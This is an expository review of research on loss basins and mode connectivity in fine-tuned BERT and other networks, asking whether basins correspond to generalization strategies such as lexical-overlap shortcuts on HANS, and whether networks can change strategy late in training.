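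Testing the same line on out-of-domain data need not reveal a barrier either. If the right answer to (1, −1) is 1, the loss there rises from 0 at (1, 0) to 4 at (0, 1) without peaking in between, and Entezari's formula gives a barrier of zero. The difference in loss between the two endpoints does reveal the different strategies.

Real networks are not linear in their weights, but their linear approximations become more accurate as the kernel stabilizes. A network could therefore still shift its reliance from one cue to another after committing to a basin, by moving along directions that the training data barely constrain, and the definition of a basin does not rule this out.

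Basin membership can therefore identify which networks can be averaged without losing performance on a particular dataset. For copies trained from one starting point, it also roughly indicates how similar their functions are. But it cannot identify the rule a network follows, because networks in the same basin can follow different rules and the same rule can appear in many basins. To link basins to generalization strategies, researchers need to test behaviour separately, by grouping many networks by basin and checking whether the groups respond differently to inputs for which the candidate rules give different outputs.

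## Do different basins of fine-tuned BERT hold different strategies?

Testing whether models in different basins behave differently requires many models trained in the same way and a test on which their results differ. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) provided both in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights that Google released in 2018. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same examples. The copies differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of the classifier head, the final layer that turns BERT's output into a label. With 768 inputs and three possible labels, the head has 2,304 weights and a few constants, about 0.002% of the model's total.

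The copies behaved similarly on in-domain test data. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. But on one kind of out-of-domain example, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

### Shortcuts in natural language inference

The task was natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs drawn from several genres of text.

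A model can do well on MNLI without working out what the sentences mean. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three shortcuts and built a diagnostic set, HANS, to detect them. Two of the shortcuts matter most here:

- The lexical-overlap shortcut predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor".
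- The constituent shortcut predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" followed by "The artist slept".

A model using the third shortcut, subsequence, treats any unbroken run of words from the premise as entailed by it, so it wrongly labels "The actor danced" as following from "The doctor near the actor danced."

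Training on MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. Its training set contains 2,158 pairs that support the lexical-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut. For the constituent shortcut, 1,004 pairs support it and 58 contradict it.

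HANS has 10,000 examples for each shortcut, generated from ten sentence templates. In half of them the shortcut gives the right answer, and nearly all the BERT copies did well there. The other half are the diagnostic ones. HANS merges contradiction and neutral into one label, so guessing would score 50%, while a model that always follows the shortcut scores zero. The 100 copies scored as follows on the diagnostic halves:

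| Shortcut | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

Even the best copies only slightly beat guessing on lexical overlap, and all of them did badly on the other two categories. Researchers often call the high scorers "generalizing" models and the low scorers "heuristic" models, but even the high scorers are far from mastering English grammar. On sentences where only the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across copies. On passive sentences, no copy scored above 4%.

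McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss surface has many equally attractive local minima, so that small random differences in training decide which one a run reaches. They did not examine the loss surface.

### Measuring the gap between models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues studied the same 100 models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They began with the five best and five worst models on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. The loss on MNLI stayed low along the straight line between the weights of two of the best models or two of the worst, but it rose to a barrier between one of the best and one of the worst. The barrier was surprising because earlier work had found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay connected.

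Extending the comparison to all 100 models required a single number for each pair. The ordinary barrier can miss a hump if the endpoints have high loss. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on the line from one model to the other are 1.0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0. No point is above the endpoints, so the barrier is 0. But the line has two separate low points with a rise of 0.3 between them, and going downhill from each end would lead to a different one.

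The convexity gap detects this, because it takes the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the line:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over β, γ of BH( γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂ , βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂ ),

where BH is the barrier in Entezari's sense and β and γ run from 0 to 1. In the example, the sub-segment from the second point to the fourth has a barrier of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which is the convexity gap. This matters in practice because the loss on held-out MNLI examples often dropped partway between two models in the same group, so the trained models were not at the lowest points of their basins.

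Juneja and colleagues evaluated 11 networks on the line between each of the 4,950 pairs of models, using 512 randomly chosen validation examples. They then applied spectral clustering, which treats each model as a node in a graph, with stronger links between models with smaller gaps between them. It uses these links to compute new coordinates for each model (the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links), which place strongly linked models close together. An ordinary clustering algorithm can then divide the models using these coordinates. The difference between a model's distances to the two cluster centres also gives a continuous measure of where it belongs.

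The method returns two groups even if the data do not contain two, so the evidence for separate basins has to come from the gaps themselves. For BERT on MNLI, a map of all pairwise gaps shows two blocks of models, with small gaps inside each block and larger ones between them. The assignments did not change when Juneja and colleagues used only 256 examples. They got similar results with the training loss, so someone without validation data could have found the same split.

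The convexity gap also predicted behaviour better than the barrier did. When the clusters were based on barriers, a model's position relative to the two clusters correlated with its lexical-overlap accuracy at 0.49 in absolute value. With convexity gaps, the correlation was 0.65 using only 256 examples and higher using 512. Sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises when a model's weights change slightly, was a poor predictor. This counts against the idea that heuristic models simply sit in narrower basins.

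### The two clusters on MNLI

The smaller cluster contains 12 of the 100 models. The table shows each cluster's average score on this task and on two others, for which Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned their own BERT models. The last column shows the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the larger cluster.

| Training task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference in standard deviations |
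|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI, accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 | 2.5 |
| MNLI | HANS lexical overlap, accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 | 1.9 |
| QQP | QQP, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| QQP | PAWS, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| CoLA | CoLA in-domain, correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.06 |
| CoLA | CoLA out-of-domain, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

The two clusters of MNLI models differ by only half a percentage point on MNLI but by 20 points on HANS lexical overlap, even though the clustering used no HANS data. This is the strongest piece of evidence that a model's basin can help predict how it treats unfamiliar inputs.

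Based on the reported averages and spreads, though, the split between clusters accounts for only about 29% of the variance in lexical-overlap accuracy. Nearly all the rest is variation within the larger cluster, whose standard deviation is 11 percentage points. The best model in the smaller cluster scored about 16%. If scores in the larger cluster roughly follow a bell curve, eight or nine of its 88 models should score below that. So membership of the smaller basin is a good sign that a model relies on word overlap, but many of the models that rely on it heavily are probably in the other basin.

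Juneja and colleagues also note that models in the larger cluster behave slightly more like heuristic models the closer they lie to the smaller cluster. Dividing the models into two strategies is therefore a simplification, and their behaviour may be better described as a continuous range with a gap in it.

### Why the larger cluster counts as syntax-aware

Juneja and colleagues describe the larger cluster as syntax-aware and the smaller one as syntax-unaware, or similar to a "bag of words" model, whose output depends on which words appear but not on their order. The larger cluster does worse on the constituent part of HANS, so these names seem odd at first.

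They reason that a model can follow the constituent shortcut only if it has noticed which words form a clause. A model that wrongly infers "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would then have some grammatical knowledge but apply it badly. They also found that models with higher constituent accuracy tended to do worse on MNLI and on most of the diagnostic sets. One would expect the opposite if avoiding this shortcut came from better understanding. They conjecture that such models avoid it because they never learned the grammar it depends on.

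This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A clause of the premise consists of words from the premise, so the constituent shortcut is a special case of the lexical-overlap one, as *Right for the Wrong Reasons* points out. A model that strictly followed lexical overlap would therefore predict entailment on the constituent examples too, and would fail both tests. To do better on constituents, the smaller cluster's models must match words more loosely. They might, for instance, also respond to premise words that the hypothesis leaves out. Swapping subject and object leaves none out, whereas "The artist slept" leaves out "if", "actor" and "ran". A model that counted leftover words would fail the first kind of example and sometimes pass the second, without using grammar. That would still be a bag-of-words strategy, so the smaller cluster's label would still fit, but its better constituent scores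 would be weaker evidence of what the larger cluster has learned.

Juneja and colleagues also considered whether the larger cluster has learned about word position rather than syntax. They rejected this because the clusters predict accuracy less well on the subsequence examples, and the subsequence shortcut depends on position. This is weak evidence because all 100 models scored between 1% and 14% on those examples, leaving little variation to predict.

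### Paraphrases and grammatical sentences

The second task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, using QQP, a dataset of about 400,000 question pairs. Word overlap is an easy shortcut here as well. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that QQP has only about 1,000 pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words, and that 80% of those are paraphrases.

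Zhang and colleagues built PAWS to expose models that ignore word order. A program swaps words or phrases of the same type within a sentence, a language model filters out unnatural results, and five people judge each remaining pair. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its score on those questions to 85%. BERT can therefore learn to use word order for this task, but QQP barely requires it.

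Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on QQP and again found clusters. A model's cluster also predicted its F1 score on PAWS, with cluster averages of 0.436 and 0.424. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted paraphrases that are correct) with recall (the share of true paraphrases that the model finds).

It is hard to read a strategy into these numbers. About 31% of the Quora-based PAWS pairs are paraphrases. A model that called every pair a paraphrase would have a precision of 0.313 and a recall of 1, which gives

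F1 = 2 × 0.313 / (1 + 0.313) = 0.477,

higher than the average of either cluster. (This assumes that F1 refers to the "paraphrase" label, as it usually does.) The 677 pairs used for testing may contain a somewhat different share, but it would have to fall below 28% before this crude model did worse than the larger cluster. A higher F1 on PAWS therefore doesn't have to mean less reliance on word overlap, and could even mean more. The QQP clusters do behave differently on PAWS, but it is much less clear than on MNLI that one of them follows a better rule.

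The third task, CoLA, is to judge whether an English sentence is acceptable. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable but "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. The sentences come from the linguistics literature, and the out-of-domain test uses sentences from different publications than the training set. One of the 48 models accounted for every substantial convexity gap. It also had the best out-of-domain score, 0.576 compared with an average of 0.537 for the others, on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

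A model picked at random would have a 1 in 48 chance of ranking first, and a 1 in 24 chance of ranking first or last. The outlier's rank is therefore suggestive, but one model is not enough to show that a second basin exists and holds a particular strategy. Juneja and colleagues also used a different training script for CoLA because it produced more pronounced barriers, and they acknowledge that the outlier may have appeared by chance. The rare basin held the worse models on MNLI, but the outlier was the best model on CoLA, so models outside the main basin are not always worse.

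### Is it just a matter of quality?

One objection is that the clusters simply separate better models from worse ones. Models that do better in-domain usually also do better out-of-domain, so a model's basin could predict its HANS score even if basins had nothing to do with strategy. Juneja and colleagues give three replies.

The first reply concerns overlap between the clusters. On lexical overlap, every model in the smaller cluster is at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average, but on MNLI itself the best of them is only 1.0 below. The second is that constituent accuracy falls as MNLI accuracy rises. A single scale of quality can't easily explain why one cluster is better at one diagnostic test and worse at another. The third is that the CoLA outlier stood out only on the out-of-domain test. The paper's appendix puts it 0.6 standard deviations from the average in-domain,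 while its table gives 0.06. The table's figures support the smaller number, since (0.601 − 0.600)/0.017 is 0.06, which makes this reply slightly stronger than the text suggests.

The second reply is the most convincing. The first depends on which comparison one chooses. If one compares averages, the MNLI clusters are further apart in-domain (2.5 standard deviations) than on lexical overlap (1.9). The 2.5 is very imprecise because it is a difference of 0.005 divided by a spread of 0.002, both rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 4. The MNLI results therefore don't show whether basins are tied more closely to in-domain quality or to out-of-domain behaviour.

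The QQP results count against the idea that different basins hold different strategies. The clusters are 7.0 standard deviations apart on QQP and 2.4 apart on PAWS, and the best model in the smaller cluster is 5.0 below the larger cluster's average on QQP but only 0.6 below it on PAWS. Juneja and colleagues accept this and suggest that PAWS may not capture the real difference between the QQP basins. They also caution that they measured in-domain scores and convexity gaps on the same validation data, which could make the two look more closely related than they are.

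### Barriers or plain distance?

Another difficulty is that the clusters can be found without measuring loss. When Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the straight-line distance between their weights, the clusters were extremely clear on both MNLI and QQP and predicted the diagnostic scores well. Distance is also much faster to compute than convexity gaps, which took 114 GPU hours to measure for one task.

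This weakens the claim that barriers are what matters about the groups, but not the finding that the models fall into groups with different behaviour. Runs that move apart in parameter space may learn different things, and may have barriers between them simply because distant points usually do. In the extreme case, there would be no separate basins. The models would be spread around the edge of one symmetrical hump, and the convexity gap between any two would depend only on how far apart they were.

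Juneja and colleagues reply that distance changes more with the size of the gap for two models in the same cluster than for two models in different clusters. A single symmetrical hump would give the same relationship everywhere. They also argue that the shape of the loss surface determines how far apart models end up, not the other way round. Still, they allow that basins may force the models apart and that distance may then mainly determine the strategy, which the evidence doesn't rule out.

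Juneja and colleagues also easily found curved paths of nearly constant MNLI loss between heuristic and generalizing models, so the two groups are not in separate local minima in the strict sense that McCoy's conjecture suggests. The loss on the lexical-overlap examples rose partway along these paths, so a region of nearly constant MNLI loss contains models that behave noticeably differently on HANS. HANS loss fell substantially in the middle of straight lines between two heuristic models, so the heuristic basin contains models with lower HANS loss than the ones training found. Accuracy didn't consistently improve as the loss fell, and some of the drop may have come from the averaged models being less confident in their wrong answers.

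### When the clusters disappear

Basins for particular strategies do not seem to be a general feature of fine-tuning on MNLI. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer with a slightly different objective and settings. The RoBERTa models did much better on lexical overlap and did not form clear clusters. The gaps between them were about as large as those between the BERT models, so there were still barriers, but they did not separate the models by behaviour.

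Juneja and colleagues suggest that clear clusters may be a sign that a model would benefit from more pretraining. This is possible, but RoBERTa differs from BERT in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of longer pretraining. More pretraining also doesn't reliably make fine-tuning settle on one outcome. Kwok and colleagues found that for some language models it made fine-tuning less stable to small disturbances.

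In a second experiment, they again used BERT but first trained only the classifier head, with the other weights frozen, and then fine-tuned all the weights together. The gaps shrank greatly and the clusters largely disappeared, apart from a slight outlier. Training a head on fixed inputs is a convex problem without separate basins, so every run should reach nearly the same head before the rest of the network starts to change. In ordinary fine-tuning, each run starts with a different random head, which affects the first updates to BERT's own weights.

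This experiment comes closest to a causal test, because it changes the basins and then measures behaviour. The distribution of lexical-overlap scores shifted only slightly. If separate basins were the main reason that BERT copies differ on HANS, removing them should have made the scores much more alike. The small effect fits the estimate that cluster membership explains about 29% of the variance, and suggests that most of the differences McCoy and colleagues found have another source. The experiment also suggests that the random head is an important part of what sends runs to different basins. The CoLA runs, which probably differed only in data order, produced one outlier in 48, but the comparison is loose because the task and training script also changed.

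McCoy and colleagues had conjectured that models would vary even more if each copy also had its own pretraining run. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) gives evidence that pretraining matters in this way, using Pythia models, which have ten publicly available pretraining runs with different seeds. The fine-tuning data consisted of facts about invented people, cities and countries, and the out-of-domain questions required the model to combine two of these facts. Scores across pretraining runs ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million parameters, and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million.

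For the smaller size, the experiment then fine-tuned the model from the worst pretraining run while also training it to imitate the internal representations of a strong one. Its score rose to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control with similar regularization but no imitation. So how a fine-tuned model generalizes depends partly on the representations its pretraining run happened to produce. The 100 BERT copies share one pretraining run, so their clusters can reflect only what that run left undetermined.

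### Where the two groups differ inside the network

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used stitching to compare the ten of McCoy's models that did best on lexical overlap and the ten that did worst. They attached the early layers of one model directly to the later layers of another and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI.

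Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy, whichever layer they were joined at. Joining a generalizing model to a heuristic one also barely reduced accuracy when the join was early, but accuracy dropped significantly when the join was more than three quarters of the way through the layers. A separate comparison of the models' internal activations also found the difference in these later layers. Both methods used only MNLI examples, so the two groups must process ordinary inputs differently even though they usually give the same answers.

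The result supports a real difference in function between the groups. Brown and colleagues conclude that the models all build generally useful features in their early layers and diverge into memorizing or generalizing only in the final ones. But the early layers may be similar only because all the models inherited them from the same BERT and fine-tuning hardly changed them. If the random head helps to separate the runs, that would also concentrate the difference near the output. Brown and colleagues chose their models by HANS score, not by basin, and left out the 80 in the middle, so their groups would differ more clearly than the full clusters.

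Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, give a reason to doubt that a generalizing model contains a separate mechanism that replaces the shortcut. They took a single BERT fine-tuned on MNLI and searched for smaller networks inside it by switching off about half of its components, in practice attention heads. Twelve searches with different seeds each gave a subnetwork with MNLI accuracy within about three points of the full model's, but the subnetworks' HANS behaviour varied widely. On clauses that follow "if", accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One subnetwork scored 41.4% on subject-object swaps and 18.0% on the "if" examples, while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%.

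So one set of weights can contain parts that look like models with different strategies, but these parts were not independent. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including much sparser ones that failed HANS almost completely, and four of the nine attended to words that the premise and hypothesis share. Switching off three of the nine cut the full model's accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, while its MNLI accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. If these heads only implemented the lexical-overlap shortcut, switching them off should have improved the model's HANS scores. The model needs to detect shared words before it can check whether their order has changed.

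Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that generalization builds on the shortcut by adding heads that use its output. This helps explain the gradual variation among McCoy's models, since a model could have more or fewer of these added heads and could handle some sentence types without others. The three heads are in early layers, which Brown and colleagues found to be interchangeable between the two groups, so both basins may share the same word-matching heads and differ in how the later layers use them. Bhaskar and colleagues studied parts of only one model, so testing this would mean repeating their analysis on the 12 models in the smaller cluster and on a sample of the other 88.

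## Can a network still change its strategy later in training?

More training might be enough to move a BERT model out of the worse basin if it starts there. Juneja and colleagues tested this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, using the 100 models they had fine-tuned to recognize paraphrased questions from QQP. They measured the convexity gap between every pair of models at three stages of fine-tuning, and used the gaps to place each model relative to the two clusters. Some heuristic models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre.

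Juneja and colleagues conclude that training runs get trapped in basins, and that connections between models early in training may predict which heuristic a finished model will follow. Their result suggests that, for models well inside a cluster, the final basin can be predicted before fine-tuning ends. The evidence that the basin predicts the heuristic is weaker, because the two QQP clusters score almost the same on PAWS. Repeating the analysis on MNLI, where the clusters differ much more in behaviour, would be a better test.

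Fine-tuning also lasted only three epochs, and Google's training script lowers the learning rate steadily after an initial warm-up, so the models' weights would have changed less and less whether or not a basin was trapping them. Showing that a basin holds a model would require training for much longer at a learning rate that still allowed the model to move. The analysis also starts from an already pretrained BERT, so it can't show whether strategies change during pretraining.

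### Planting a shortcut

Researchers have to infer from test scores which cues a BERT model uses. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) instead added a known cue to CIFAR-10 images, a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position depended on the class. A network could then find the right label from either the box or the object. Networks tend to prefer the simplest cue that works, which here is the box.

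They made two other datasets in the same way. In one, based on CIFAR-100, the colour of the box gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. In the other, Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 picture was joined to a picture of clothing whose type corresponded to the class.

To define a mechanism, they treat each image as the product of independent hidden variables, such as the object and the position of the box. An intervention changes one of these variables at random and leaves the others alone. A model is invariant to an intervention if its average loss stays the same, and two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. For example, a model that relies only on the box is invariant to a change of object but not to a change in the box's position. The reverse is true of a model that relies only on the object.

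Lubana and colleagues trained some ResNet-18 networks on images with boxes and others on images without. They easily found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of network, but no straight ones, even after reordering the neurons. This matches what Juneja and colleagues found with BERT. The networks along the curved paths also responded differently to images with altered boxes, so the mechanism can change along a path while the loss stays low.

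### What a missing connection implies

On this basis, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after accounting for symmetries such as the order of the neurons. But mechanistically dissimilar models can also be linearly connected. For example, solutions that rely on different cues are linearly connected in the two-cue model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. They acknowledge such cases but expect them to be rare in practice. They argue that gradient descent tends to make a network use all equally simple cues, so two networks that rely on different cues will usually rely on cues of different complexity.

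They also offer a proof for a simplified network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/N) Σ max(0, wᵢ · x),

where N is the number of neurons and wᵢ holds the weights of neuron i. Suppose two such networks fit the training data perfectly, and so does every network on the line between them. For any one training example, the output then has to stay constant along the line. Each neuron's contribution either changes at a steady rate or bends upwards at the point where the neuron switches on or off. All the contributions have the same positive weight in the sum, so these bends can't cancel, and the output can stay constant only if no neuron switches. Linearly connected networks must therefore have the same neurons active on every training example. Lubana and colleagues then argue that networks relying on cues of different complexity cannot match in this way, whatever the order of their neurons.

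This argument supports only the converse of the conjecture, that networks with different mechanisms lack a connection. Proving the conjecture itself, that networks without a connection have different mechanisms, would require showing that networks with the same mechanism can always be connected. The paper's only evidence for this is from experiments, in which small networks that had learned the same cue could be connected, in one case only after reordering. So the conjecture remains unproved even in the simplified case.

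The conjecture would also be hard to refute. A failed search for a reordering does not show that none exists, and two disconnected models that respond alike to every intervention tried so far may still differ on another one. The RoBERTa models had large gaps between them that did not correspond to their behaviour on HANS. This result is consistent with the conjecture only if the models differ in some way that HANS does not test.

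### Fine-tuning on clean data

Lubana and colleagues next asked whether further training could remove the reliance on the box. They took VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs, as long as the original training, on images without any. The outcome depended mainly on the learning rate at the start of fine-tuning:

- With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box.
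- With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one ignored the box.
- If the box had predicted the label perfectly in the original training data, a barrier appeared and the behaviour changed even with a small learning rate.

The last case arises because a network that can get every label from the box learns nothing useful about the objects, so it must learn a new mechanism when the boxes disappear. A network trained with boxes on only some of its images has already learned to recognize objects to some extent, and can build on that without changing its response to boxes.

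The shortcut could persist because the clean images contained no boxes, so a network's response to boxes could not cause errors on them. Images with misleading boxes would have penalized the shortcut directly. The experiment therefore shows that a strategy can persist through long training when the data do not test it, as is common in practice, but it does not show that the strategy would persist if the data contradicted it.

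Lubana and colleagues note that a large learning rate can also distort the useful features a network has already learned, so that fine-tuning needs nearly as much data as training from scratch.

### Forcing a barrier

If a missing connection implies a different mechanism, one way to change a model's mechanism is to push it away until there is a barrier between it and the original. Connectivity-based fine-tuning does this by minimizing the sum of three terms:

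1. The ordinary cross-entropy loss on a small set of clean images.
2. A barrier term, |1 − L(θ(α))|, where L is the loss on images with boxes and θ(α) is a randomly chosen network on the line between the current model and the original. The term is smallest when the loss there is 1, which corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about 37%. Without this target, the optimizer could raise the loss indefinitely.
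3. An invariance term, which compares the network's average internal representation of each class with and without boxes and penalizes the squared distance between them.

Lubana and colleagues tested the method with 2,500 clean images. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original training images had boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning used a medium learning rate. Random guessing would score 10%.

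| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the right position for the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network's predictions still followed the box almost everywhere, even when the picture showed something else. After connectivity-based fine-tuning, the box made little difference, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points. So the network could still change its strategy long after its original training had finished.

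It is less clear that the barrier produced the change. When Lubana and colleagues removed the barrier term, accuracy with randomly placed boxes was still 69.3%, so most of the improvement on this measure did not require it. The network still relied partly on the shortcut, scoring 93% with the box in the right position and 75.8% with no box. Removing the barrier term mattered much more on CIFAR-100, where it cut accuracy with randomized boxes from 36.4% to 17.5%.

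Removing the invariance term instead left accuracy at 68.8% on CIFAR-10. On Dominoes, however, the network scored 74.2% without the clothing cue and only 40.4% with the correct one, so it had learned to treat the cue as evidence against the right answer. The barrier term probably encourages this, because some of the randomly chosen networks lie very close to the current model, and raising their loss makes the current model do badly on images with a correct cue. A barrier can therefore move a model away from its old mechanism without making the new one any better.

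The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is also somewhat uneven, because the new method reuses the images with boxes in two of its three terms, while ordinary fine-tuning uses only the clean images. To use the new method, a developer would have to know which cue to remove and have examples both with and without it.

### Changes of rule without new data

In those experiments, the researchers changed the training data or the loss, but a network can also change its rule while both stay the same. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule produces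 "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?".

Sentences like this did not appear among the training questions, so accuracy on them shows which rule a model follows. Murty and colleagues had earlier found that transformers can switch from the linear rule to the hierarchical one long after their in-domain accuracy has levelled off, which they called structural grokking. Qin and colleagues trained each model for 300,000 steps and tested it every 2,000. Training loss and in-domain accuracy were stable in every run, but in some runs accuracy on the diagnostic sentences kept rising and falling. The runs with stable accuracy on these sentences had generally committed to one of the rules.

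This is the clearest evidence here against the idea that a network's strategy is always settled early. But the swings may not be complete changes of rule. The less stable a run was, the less consistently its final model applied either rule, so an unstable model may hold a shifting mixture of the two. Qin and colleagues also measured instability as the average change in accuracy from one test to the next, which could miss a single late switch. A run that went once from 0% to 100% over 150 tests would average less than one percentage point of change per test and look stable.

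They attribute late switching to competition within the training data. Some sentences favour the linear rule and others the hierarchical one, and a model trained on only one kind learns the matching rule straight away. If they are right, how long a model can still change its strategy depends on the data as well as on the number of training steps.

### Does the run leave its basin?

One could easily check whether such a switch takes the network out of its basin. This would require saving the weights shortly before and after the switch, then measuring the training loss on the straight line between them. Nobody appears to have published this measurement for a change of rule, either in grammar tasks or in ordinary grokking, which starts from memorization.

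The closest evidence comes from Lin and Wang's *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. In one of their tasks, a network learns to decide whether two whole numbers have the same parity. In the run they describe in most detail, the network fit its training data perfectly by epoch 375 but reached 95% test accuracy only around epoch 9,600. They copied the network at many points in between, raised or lowered each copy's weight decay for 500 epochs, and then restored the original setting. Once a copy and the undisturbed run had each reached 95% test accuracy, they measured the barrier in test loss between the two.

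The barrier fell quickly for disturbances starting around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance level, and was close to zero for later ones. Stronger weight decay could still make the network generalize sooner, and weaker weight decay could delay it, but these later disturbances had little effect on which basin the network reached.

So the basin of the final solution can become fixed well before the final strategy is visible. A test at epoch 6,000 would have shown only memorization, even though the network's later solution was already largely determined. Current behaviour can therefore be a poor basis for predicting final behaviour, even after the outcome is fixed.

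Lin and Wang compared finished networks with each other, so their result doesn't show whether a run crosses a barrier on its way from memorizing to generalizing. They also chose runs with a long plateau and a sharp rise. Only 105 of 1,000 runs on this task met their criteria, and they analysed the first 30. The timing may differ in runs that generalize more gradually.

*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) interpolated between different epochs of a single run in which the learning rate repeatedly jumped back up and then fell. The loss on the line between two epochs tended to rise above the loss at both ends, but the experiments did not support the popular claim that such runs settle in one local minimum and then escape to another. The study was about how this training method works and did not test whether the network changed its strategy.

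### Crossing a ridge or following a valley

Theories of grokking disagree about whether there is a ridge to cross. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a memorizing network as stuck behind a barrier until noise happens to carry it over. In its simplified model, the waiting time τ follows

ln τ ∝ B/η,

where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. Doubling the batch size would then roughly square the waiting time. This can't be the explanation in general, because Lin and Wang's networks saw the whole training set at every step, which removes the noise from random batches, and they still grokked.

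*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also describes grokking as a transition between competing basins. The basins differ in their local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold falls. But the theory concerns which basin is favoured in an average over all possible weights, given a large amount of data. It does not model the path SGD takes, so it leaves open whether a training run crosses a loss barrier between basins.

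*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a network doesn't need to climb to a higher training loss to change its strategy. All the weights with low training loss form one region, and all those with low validation loss form another. In this account, a network that groks first enters the part of the training region outside the validation region, then moves through the training region until it reaches the overlap. It keeps moving after it classifies every training example correctly because its cross-entropy loss is still above zero and can fall further.

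To support this picture, they joined independently trained networks by curved paths on the standard grokking task, addition modulo 97. Along these paths, loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%. This makes a connected low-loss region plausible, but the paths connected trained networks to each other and did not follow a training run as it changed strategy. Tian and colleagues also distinguish such curved paths from linear mode connectivity.

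They found that the choice of training examples can prevent the late switch from memorization to a general rule. Since a + b = b + a, they split the data so that both versions of each sum were always in the training set or both in the validation set. The training set was still half of all the examples, and the network and training settings were unchanged, but validation accuracy stayed low across ten seeds. A random half contains at least one version of about three quarters of the distinct sums, while the paired split contains only half of them.

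A small linear model shows how a network can change its strategy late in training without leaving its basin. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ again, but suppose that in the training data the second cue is always three times the first and the target equals the first. The training loss is then proportional to (w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)². A run that reaches (1, 0) relies only on the first cue and has zero loss, but weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards the smallest ones that fit the data. These are (0.1, 0.3), which get nine tenths of the output from the second cue.

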